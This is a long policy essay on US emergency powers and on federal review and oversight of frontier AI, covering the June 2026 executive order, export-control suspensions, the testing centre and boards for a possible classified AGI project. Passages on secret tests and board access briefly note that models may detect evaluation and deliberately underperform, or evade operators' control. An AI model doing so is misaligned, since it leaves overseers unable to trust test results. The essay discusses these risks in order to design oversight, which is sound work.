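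Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult government biologists before they do anything that might wipe out a protected species. If the biologists object, the agency can apply to the Endangered Species Committee, a group of senior officials nicknamed the God Squad. The committee can grant an exemption if five of its seven members find that there is no reasonable alternative and that the action's benefits clearly outweigh those of protecting the species. But it must grant one if the defense secretary finds the exemption "necessary for reasons of national security".

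In March 2026 Pete Hegseth became the first defense secretary to use this clause, finding that national security required an exemption for oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico. Government biologists had concluded in 2025 that ships serving the industry would probably jeopardise the Rice's whale, of which only about fifty remain. The finding removed the committee's power to refuse, so it could not weigh the harm to the whale against the value of the oil. The committee granted the exemption on 31 March, and environmental groups challenged it in court. They can argue that an entire offshore industry is too broad a subject for a national-security finding, but Congress gave judges no standard for deciding when an exemption is necessary.

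The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other customers' orders when he thinks this necessary for national defence. Congress has since defined national defence to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce, that defence depends on it, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. No board has to agree, and most of the usual procedures for making regulations do not apply.

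The Act can be used to go around regulators, though it does not name any. In March 2026 Wright used it to order Sable Offshore, an oil company, to restart a California pipeline that had been shut since a spill in 2015 and that state agencies had not cleared to reopen. The administration argued that a federal order under the Act overrode state law. If courts accept that argument, the administration could use the Act to override state regulators much as it used section 202(c) to override Michigan's, but without that section's 90-day limit.

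### The National Emergencies Act

None of these four laws requires a national emergency declaration. The energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day in office in 2025 rests on a separate law, the National Emergencies Act of 1976. According to Harvard EELP's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), he cited high energy prices, inadequate supply and threats from hostile foreign actors, and excluded wind, solar and storage projects from the measures meant to speed up development. The declaration also signaled to agencies that he wanted them to use whatever emergency powers they had. Ending it would not by itself have closed Campbell, because Wright made his own finding under the Federal Power Act.

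Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to control presidents' use of emergency powers. It had found that several old emergencies, including one from the Korean War, were still in force and that presidents had been using powers tied to them. A president must now publish his declaration and name which of the more than a hundred available statutes he intends to use. An emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Both houses must also meet every six months to consider whether to end it.

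Legal controls on national emergencies are weak because a president can renew an emergency by issuing a brief notice. The one over Iran has been in force since 1979. Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held, in a case about a different law, that such votes were unconstitutional because a measure with legal effect must go to the president. Congress changed the emergency law in 1985, and it can now end an emergency only by passing a resolution that the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in both houses.

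In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border to pay for a wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. Congress did end the Covid emergency in 2023, when President Biden signed its resolution a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself. In February 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution to end Trump's energy emergency by 52 votes to 47. Congressional leaders can also avoid a vote. That spring the House adopted a rule that stopped days from counting towards the deadline for voting on Trump's tariff emergencies.

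Members of the president's party have little reason to vote against an emergency they expect him to keep anyway. Lawsuits have therefore been a more effective check than votes in Congress, and they usually challenge how a president used emergency powers.

### Learning Resources v. Trump

In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which a president can use after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. He had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit. The Act lets a president freeze foreign assets and "regulate" imports, and he argued that regulating imports included taxing them. Using the Act let him bypass both the trade commissioners' injury finding and the commerce secretary's investigation under section 232.

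The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against President Trump in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 mentions neither tariffs nor duties, and that no earlier president had used it to impose them. He and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the rule that extraordinary powers need clear permission in a statute, a rule Gorsuch raised again in *Slaughter*. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the Act's words was enough to decide the case. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports and that the clear-permission rule should not apply to foreign affairs.

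Only three justices used that rule, so the decision does not establish that the rule governs national-security claims. The decision does show that judges will not read a missing power into a statute because the president has declared an emergency. The justices did not ask whether the trade deficit was really an emergency, and they left intact the president's powers under the Act to freeze assets and block trade with foreign countries.

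The ruling also left Trump's other tariff powers alone. The same day, he announced a 10 per cent tariff on most imports under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers serious balance-of-payments problems. Section 122 also requires no finding by the International Trade Commission, but its tariffs cannot exceed 15 per cent and end after 150 days unless Congress extends them. The section 232 tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars stayed in place, and he could add others after an investigation by his own commerce secretary. The limits that now constrain him most are section 122's rate cap and time limit, which Congress set in advance.

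## Federal review of frontier AI models, 2025 to 2026

The energy secretary had to bypass state regulators and FERC to keep the Campbell plant open. There was no such regulator for frontier AI models, those at or near the most capable level in existence, because Congress has not given any commission the job of judging them. In June 2026 President Trump gave the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency.

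By November 2026 several groups judged some aspect of these models, either for the government or under an agreement with it.

| Who judges | What they judge | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| NSA director | Whether a model's hacking ability puts it under early review | Other agencies, and developers "as appropriate" |
| Commerce Department, through export controls | Whether foreigners may use a model | The company, as an order |
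| CAISSI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department | How capable and how safe a model is | Other agencies; it no longer publishes reports |
| Super Intelligence Force | AI risks across the economy, and what to do about them | The president and his chief of staff |
| Auditors hired by AI companies | Whether a company's own controls work | The company's board |

The president can dismiss the head of each of the four government bodies, and the auditors work for the companies they check.

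### What the June order created

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave access only to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks. Officials then spent weeks arguing over how the government should check such models before release. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

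Section 3 of the order sets up the review in these steps:

- The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
- The NSA director decides the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
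- If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency, the NSA, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The NSA director must consult the White House's cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but not NIST, which has a consulting role only in designing the wider framework. That role was a late addition, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compared the order with a draft that the administration rejected in May.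 The draft also gave the government up to 90 days of access, while some people in the industry had wanted 14.

The text is somewhat unclear about whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads it as giving him both jobs. Either way, he has no fixed term to protect him, and Trump dismissed an earlier director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025.

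The director has much less power over companies than a nuclear commissioner does. A developer can decline to take part, and Section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance before release. Even if the test showed that a model could do great damage, the order would not let the director keep it off the market. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so neither a company nor a member of the public could use it to challenge a decision in court.

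The companies liked it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both called the order an important step, and that Google welcomed it too.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the test and the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the White House declined to publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

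The think tank IAPS anticipated part of this problem in June. The order says the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not specify what goes into the threshold or how much of it officials will make public. A company outside the process cannot tell from public documents whether its next model will qualify.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

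On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos and Fable. Export-control law restricts sending sensitive technology abroad, and it generally treats giving that technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export too. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so the department's order shut the models down worldwide. This account comes from Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. He argued that the government has enormous power to treat frontier AI as a security asset, but no coherent rules on when to use it or by what standard.

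Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), called the administration's conduct a "stark contradiction" of the June order. This is fair as a description of policy, since Trump had just promised not to require permission for releases, but less convincing as a matter of law. The promise covers only what Section 3 authorises, and a later section preserves the powers other laws give departments. Officials could keep the review voluntary and still use export controls against a company.

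OpenAI was the next to launch a major model. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and explained that the government had asked it to start that way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release. The delay lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI agreed to it knowing what had happened to Anthropic a fortnight earlier. But the voluntary framework was still more than three weeks from its deadline, so the government was deciding when a company could release a model before it had finished writing the procedure.

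Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the government. According to the Center for American Progress, it had tried to negotiate the terms of a contract to supply AI for classified military systems. Since February, the Defense Department had been trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems, and the two sides were in federal court over it. In the same month as the suspension, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the department's directive on autonomous weapons.

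This history makes it hard to judge the June suspension. Conner's article, though hostile to the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It is reasonable to keep a model that can break into computer systems from foreign intelligence services. But the Commerce Department had no published standard for judging Anthropic, and an outsider cannot tell whether the decision was about hacking or was influenced by a contract dispute. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* makes a complaint that also applies to the companies. If no institution checks a developer's claims about its model, those claims can end up determining what the public may use.

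Courts might have supplied some of the missing rules. Late in June thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quoted a commentator who expected judges to settle the dispute and wondered who, apart from the companies, would have standing to sue. He thought it should matter that the product is a *language* model, which raises free-speech questions. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a challenger would mainly have to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Companies that need the government's goodwill for their next release also have a reason not to sue.

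### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The government already had a civilian unit that tested frontier models. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early in Trump's second term. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the president's preferred term for AI. Its staff tested models before release, under agreements with the companies, and published their findings on each model's abilities. It has one director and no board, so it is not strictly an expert body, but nothing else in the government came closer to one for frontier AI.

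AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November 2026, put the centre's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April the White House asked the centre's director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days after he started. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has also been its acting director.

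In May, White House officials told the centre to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while the agencies put the new order into effect. The Journal's sources described a dispute over authority. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in judging models, while some of their colleagues complained that the order had given a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre. A White House spokeswoman said the entire administration was working closely together.

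The instruction to stop publishing was supposed to last only while officials carried out the order. In August, after the order's last deadline had passed, members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped. The centre was still not publishing in November, though its staff had continued to test models for other agencies.

Moving the centre under the White House took longer. In the spring, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage it. On 12 October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and Kratsios, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials who asked not to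 be named told AP that staff had recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

If that account is right, the informality matters because an informal reporting line leaves no document to challenge. When Trump put the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules under White House review, he signed an order that anyone could read and that lawyers could compare with the statute. There is no public evidence that the centre's staff had reached a finding the White House disliked, or that anyone has since altered a test result, but the reports were how outsiders could have noticed either.

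### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

During the summer, several AI companies disclosed that their models had taken part in cyberattacks, and in September an Anthropic engineer resigned and publicly warned about the technology's dangers. Trump responded by asking the companies for "tremendous self-policing". On 29 September, he and six of the companies signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

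Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted. They will monitor their models during training and use, particularly for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor will test the same controls, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure managers fix any problems.

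The third layer is a weaker outside check than it appears, because the government does not appoint the auditor and there is no common method of testing. The companies will work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. They can also limit what an evaluator sees, or stop using one. By November the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises. The accord sets no legal penalty for companies that choose not to be strict, though a company that wanted to be could still learn a lot from a good auditor.

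Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force a few days later and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). It had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026)). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names eight participants, none of whom is an AI researcher. Clayton chairs the group, and the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and the investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants.

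The Force has 120 days, until around February 2027, to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The White House has released little detail about the Force's powers, but what is known suggests that it can only coordinate and recommend. Its charter covers whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which implies that officials do not think a general duty exists yet. The Force nonetheless began by telling the companies to report such incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

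Its members have legal powers of their own, however. Ferguson's commission can investigate and sue companies, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss its members at will. Hegseth decides whose AI the armed forces buy. The Justice Department has set up a task force to support Clayton's, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. When the department's task force asks, prosecutors should notify it as an AI investigation begins and again before they bring charges or settle. It is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, so members of the Force could learn early about a case against an AI company. A company that ignored a request from Clayton would have to consider what all of these agencies might do.

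Clayton has said that he expects rules to develop through dialogue, and pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, both independent bodies that Congress created, manage risk. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that Congress has not authorised Clayton's own group. Trump also asked for a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the modern counterpart of the committee Nixon closed in 1973. Sacks sits on that council as well.

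### Secret tests and public rules

Secrecy makes sense for the test itself. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold while keeping most of its abilities. Foreign hackers could also use a published list of the skills that worry the NSA to decide what to build. NSA analysts see intelligence about real attacks that a civilian tester would not, and they know far more about breaking into computers than a centre with $10 million a year could.

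Speed also counts in the administration's favour. Agencies had two months to build the new process, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not rewrite its rules in 18 months, and AI companies release new models every few months. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) defended the order as giving the government an "early look" at powerful models without a licensing regime. Sacks had warned that an overzealous testing process could slow the companies down, whoever ran it, and a 30-day limit partly addresses that concern. Some people who spoke to AP also thought moving the testing centre closer to Trump could bring it more influence and money.

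These are good reasons for hiding the questions, but most of them do not apply to the rules. The government could publish who decides, how long a review may last, what a company can do if it disagrees, and how officials choose the trusted partners, without telling a foreign hacker anything useful. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already publishes its licensing rules while keeping secret the details of how plants defend themselves against attack. The absence of public rules also makes abuse easier to imagine. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, suggested that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other. Nobody has produced evidence of this, but the present secrecy might make it difficult to find.

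The test is also narrow because it measures only hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but evaded its operators' control or could help someone make a biological weapon might never reach the threshold. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told AP that treating AI safety as a security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Having the NSA as judge makes this more likely, since its expertise is in communications and computer security.

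The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It helps defend American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that is very good at finding software flaws would be useful for both. An agency that wants to use a model has a reason to examine it quickly and delay sharing what it finds. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar conflict. The NSA's conflict is inferred from its work, and no public record shows that it has affected a decision.

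Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, assess the models before the agencies decide, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres routinely do classified work and do not rely on money from AI companies, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and which ended its contract with MITRE for the JASON scientists in 2019. They could catch a technical error, but might find it harder to tell the department that it was wrong about a threat.

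## Could a board withstand security claims over a classified AGI program?

Executive Order 14409 covers models that private companies build. Some writers, and one commission that advises Congress, want the government to build the next generation itself. Their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A classified AGI program would have no customers, competitors or outside testers to notice a dangerous model. Any check on the president would have to come from people with legal access to the program.

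### Proposals for a government AGI project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations to Congress. The first was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commission did not propose a body to check whether the resulting models were safe.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted such a project earlier that year. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to pay trillions for chips and power, and the government to take charge. He wants this partly for oversight, because he thinks "random CEOs" should not control such a technology and the government would bring a "sane chain of command". For further oversight he relies on existing checks and balances. *Aschenbrenner's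 Receipts* quotes his claim that these "have held for over 200 years".

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is more worried, warning that the traditional checks were not designed for so much concentrated power. It calls for mechanisms "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" to keep any one person or group from using the technology unchecked. The analogy is a poor one for that purpose because the American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, as War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* points out. Members of Congress have introduced bills to change this because they do not want the decision to rest with one person.

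*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for oversight. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should start such a project. If it does, she wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to stop the project from training a large model at a new level of computing power or using a finished model internally for research. The staff would first have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it. She doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

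Any worried technician could also briefly halt a training run, but prolonging the halt would require more senior approval. The president could order a halt too. For appointments, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The safety board inspects the Energy Department's weapons plants and can require the department to respond to its recommendations, but not to accept them. Her plan covers who would join the new board and how it would vote, but not how members would be protected from dismissal. She published it three months after Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

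*An international project to develop AGI*, from the research organisation Forethought, tentatively proposes a project that a coalition of democracies would sponsor and oversee. One attraction is that a president could not dismiss another country's representatives. Its companion piece, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, acknowledges that involving more governments would mean more bureaucracy and more places for secrets to leak.

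Other writers oppose centralising the work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls a US national project "very dangerous" and unlikely to achieve its aims, partly because it would alarm other countries. Lawfare published the objection that secret, centralised development would undermine public trust and the diffusion of power on which democracy depends. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* argues that if AGI turns out to be an ingredient in thousands of products, the government can keep its military uses secret without controlling the whole industry.

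Leaving AGI to companies would not solve the problem of control either. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that corporate governance was never meant to restrain political power, and that a chief executive with AGI might outwit his board or collude with it. Congress has so far concentrated on the companies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), three members of the House describe a bill that would give the government "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. That authority would be of little use if the government were developing the model and the president wanted it.

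### A board with a veto

Suppose Congress creates a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes, but with a simple majority vote. It has a quorum of three and five Senate-confirmed experts, who serve staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. A classified AGI program may not train or deploy a more capable model until the board approves. The president says that a rival country is months ahead, shows the members little of the evidence, and asks for approval. They refuse by three votes to two, and he orders the training run anyway.

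A large training run lasts weeks or months, so how quickly the courts rule matters as much as what they decide. Earlier cases give a rough idea of how long a challenge might take.

| Dispute | Time from the government's act to a ruling |
|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | 8 weeks, to a final ruling against Truman |
| Mark Zaid's clearance, 2025 | 9 months, to a temporary order restoring it |
| Rebecca Slaughter's dismissal, 2025 | 15 months, to a final ruling for Trump |
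| First Campbell coal plant order, 2025 | Almost 16 months, by which time the order had expired |
| Dismissals from the privacy board, 2025 | No final ruling after 22 months |

If the president overrules the board, he defies a statute. Under *Youngstown*, he could win only if the Constitution put the matter beyond Congress's control. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), over a law on how passports describe Jerusalem, because the power to recognise foreign governments belongs to the president alone. Weapons programs are different because the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, fund them and make rules for them, so a court that reached the question would probably rule against the president on training. He would have a better case for using a finished model in the middle of a battle, because he commands the forces.

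That ruling would be hard to get. The steel companies sued within hours because Truman had announced that he was seizing their mills, but few people would know about a secret training run. The contractor might be happy to obey, and judges might treat a complaint from the board as a quarrel inside the executive branch. The House of Representatives would have a better chance. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit let it sue over money that Trump had spent on a border wall, although the Supreme Court later vacated the ruling because the case had become moot.

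A judge might also find a violation and still let the training run continue. Government lawyers would cite *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on Navy sonar exercises that could harm whales. The Court did not decide whether the Navy had broken environmental law, because it thought the need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm.

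Bypassing the board might be easier than defying it. The president could find that the new model was no more capable than the last one, or that the training run was only a research test, much as he classed private test reactors as research in 2025. He could have a company train the model under a defence contract, and the Defense Production Act might let him compel the company to accept it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might also use the Act to give a government project most of the available computing power, though how far it allows this is contested. He could also run the project as covert action.

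A court would then have to compare the statutes. If the board's law applied, regardless of any other law, to every model trained with federal money or at federal direction using more than a stated amount of computing power, the president would probably lose. Outsiders can measure computing power. If the law applied only to "more capable" models, judges would be reluctant to contradict the program's own scientists about which models qualified. Either way, the Campbell case suggests a wait of more than a year.

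The president could shut board members out by revoking their clearances or ruling that they did not need to know the details. Under *Egan* and later decisions relying on it, courts would mostly refuse to intervene unless Congress had clearly provided otherwise. The board's statute could therefore guarantee members access for as long as they served, but nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would accept that limit on the president's control of classified information.

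The effect of denying members access would depend on what the law says happens if the board does not act. If the program needs the board's approval, members who cannot see the test results can refuse it, and the president would again have to overrule them. If silence counts as consent after a deadline, the president only has to wait. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this weakness in a proposed framework for company models, under which government evaluators could not block a release and developers could proceed if the evaluation was late. The institute concluded that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that the evaluators had enough staff to keep up.

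The president could also let the board members in but have officials show them only selected results. This would be hard to detect in AI, because some models can tell when they are being tested and may deliberately underperform. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving members the same access to data centres, information and staff that on-site contractors have.

Firing the board's members would be the fastest way for a president to override it. The dismissals would take effect the same day, and after the *Wilcox* order, a judge would be unlikely to reinstate the members during the case. The members could argue that *Slaughter* concerned agencies that act against private parties, while they supervise only the government. That argument would probably fail, because an official who can veto a weapons project has more power over the executive than a trade regulator has.

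The president would still need an approval. If he dismissed two of the three members who voted no, the remaining three would be a quorum and could approve the run that afternoon by two to one, unless the last opponent stayed away to deny them a quorum. If he had started with only one supporter, he would need to fill a seat first. The law on temporary appointments generally does not cover members of such boards, and the Senate can prevent recess appointments by never taking a long enough recess. After Hanson's dismissal, it took about six months to bring the Nuclear Regulatory Commission back to five members.

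Abolishing the board would help the president least. He cannot repeal the statute, and the power Nixon used in 1973 to reorganise agencies by sending Congress a plan expired in 1984. He could dismiss all five members and nominate no replacements, but then no one could approve the run. His lawyers would have only the untested argument that an emergency excuses a president from waiting for a board he has emptied himself. They would probably lose, but the run could be over before a court ruled.

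### Votes the president cannot supply alone

Congress can close the gap in the voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests that, after *Slaughter*, Congress could require a supermajority as well as a quorum. On a five-seat board, for example, it could require four votes however many members were serving. The president would then gain nothing by dismissing opponents until the Senate had confirmed replacements. If no more than three members could belong to one party, he would also need the vote of at least one member from outside his party.

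Under the same rule, two stubborn members could also block a run the country needs, and so could a Senate that refused to confirm anyone. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could leave an agency unable to act quickly "or at all". The president would also have a better excuse for ignoring a board that could not act. Congress could reduce this danger by guaranteeing a Senate vote on each nominee within a few days, so that elected politicians would have to take responsibility for a deadlock. A Republican president would need Democratic votes to fill the board in the Congress elected in November 2026, where Democrats have at least 56 of the 100 Senate seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

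The constitutional position is good but not certain. The Congressional Research Service says the Supreme Court has never questioned "generally applicable" procedural rules for agencies, but a rule for one board that controls one secret program is narrower. According to the Court's official summary of *Slaughter*, Congress may not "saddle" a president with people he cannot work with. A supermajority rule lets him dismiss anyone he likes, but a hostile court might decide that it has much the same effect.

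### Investigators who answer to Congress

Congress could instead put the experts in the legislative branch, where the president cannot dismiss them. Two decisions limit what they could do there. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) concerned the Federal Election Commission, where congressional leaders had chosen four of the six voting members. The Supreme Court held that only officers appointed as the Constitution prescribes may exercise significant authority under federal law. People chosen by Congress therefore could not write rules or bring lawsuits, though they could gather information as a congressional committee does.

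*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) was about the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency. A deficit law had him calculate spending cuts that the president then had to make. The Supreme Court held that he may not execute the laws because Congress can remove him. In 1991 the Court also struck down a review board of members of Congress that could veto decisions about Washington's airports.

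A legislative body could therefore inspect a classified AGI program, test its models and report what it found, but its refusal could not stop a run. A rule that cut off funding after an unfavourable report would probably fail too, as a disguised veto. Congress could more safely forbid spending on a run until 60 days after the body had received the test results, whatever it then concluded, because the statute would impose the delay rather than the investigators. The Supreme Court approvingly cited this kind of "report and wait" rule in 1983, in the same decision that stopped Congress from ending emergencies without the president's signature.

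The board's weak point would be access to records. The comptroller general can normally sue for records that an agency withholds, but not for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. A president could easily designate a program built to beat a foreign rival that way. Congress would have to give the board a stronger right of access and withhold funding if the executive did not honour it.

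Congress's Office of Technology Assessment did this kind of work in 1984, when the physicist Ashton Carter, who had access to classified studies, wrote a paper for it on space-based missile defence. Carter concluded that the near-perfect defence President Reagan hoped for was too remote a prospect to guide policy. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office refused. Reagan could not close the office, but Congress did in 1995 to save about $20 million a year.

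### Approval by a court

Federal judges are even better protected than legislative staff, and they could have the power to block a training run. Congress could require an order from a special court before each run, as it does for surveillance. But few judges could tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Justice Jackson, who wrote the most influential opinion against Truman's steel seizure, had argued in 1948 that courts had "neither aptitude, facilities nor responsibility" for reviewing presidents' decisions on foreign affairs, which may rest on secret intelligence. The Constitution also limits federal judges to deciding legal disputes, and whether to risk training a model looks like a policy question.

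These problems shrink if the court has less to decide. A judge could check that the board had received all the test results, that it had voted, and that the application included any dissents. That is close to what a judge does with a warrant. The surveillance law also lets the attorney general begin surveillance in an emergency and apply to the court within seven days. A similar rule would suit training, since a week's head start matters little and the judge could still order the run to stop. It would suit deployment less well, because engineers may connect a model to many other systems in a week.

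The judge would still depend on honest applications. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The surveillance court had approved all of them. An expert with a security clearance arguing the other side would help, if the executive could not withdraw the clearance.

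### Notice to a joint committee

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave Congress a way to oversee a secret weapons program. It created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives whom the president could not dismiss, and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee had its own staff with access to secrets, and all legislation on atomic energy went through it. From 1954, agreements to share nuclear technology with other countries could take effect only 30 days after they were submitted to the committee.

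The Joint Committee was independent, but it was not cautious. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and William Borden, who had run its staff, later wrote the letter that led to Oppenheimer losing his clearance. The scientists who urged restraint served on a different committee, appointed by the president. In later years the Joint Committee promoted nuclear power so strongly that critics thought it was too close to the agency it oversaw, and Congress dissolved it in 1977. A joint committee on AI might also push for a faster program.

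Members of such a committee could learn about a reckless order and be barred from discussing it publicly. The executive has a reason to require secrecy, because members do leak. Senator Edwin Johnson, who sat on the Joint Committee, revealed the hydrogen bomb debate on television in 1949. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may limit notice to eight congressional leaders. But legislators who know a secret can still hold up money and bills, and McMahon's campaign shows how much pressure an informed chairman can put on a president.

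For that to work, the notice would have to go out without a decision by the president. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a system modeled on CRITIC, which the government has used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence warnings to top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The new system would report dangerous capabilities to the president and the board at once, and Congress could add a committee to the recipients. But the NSA would run it, so officials could still turn it off.

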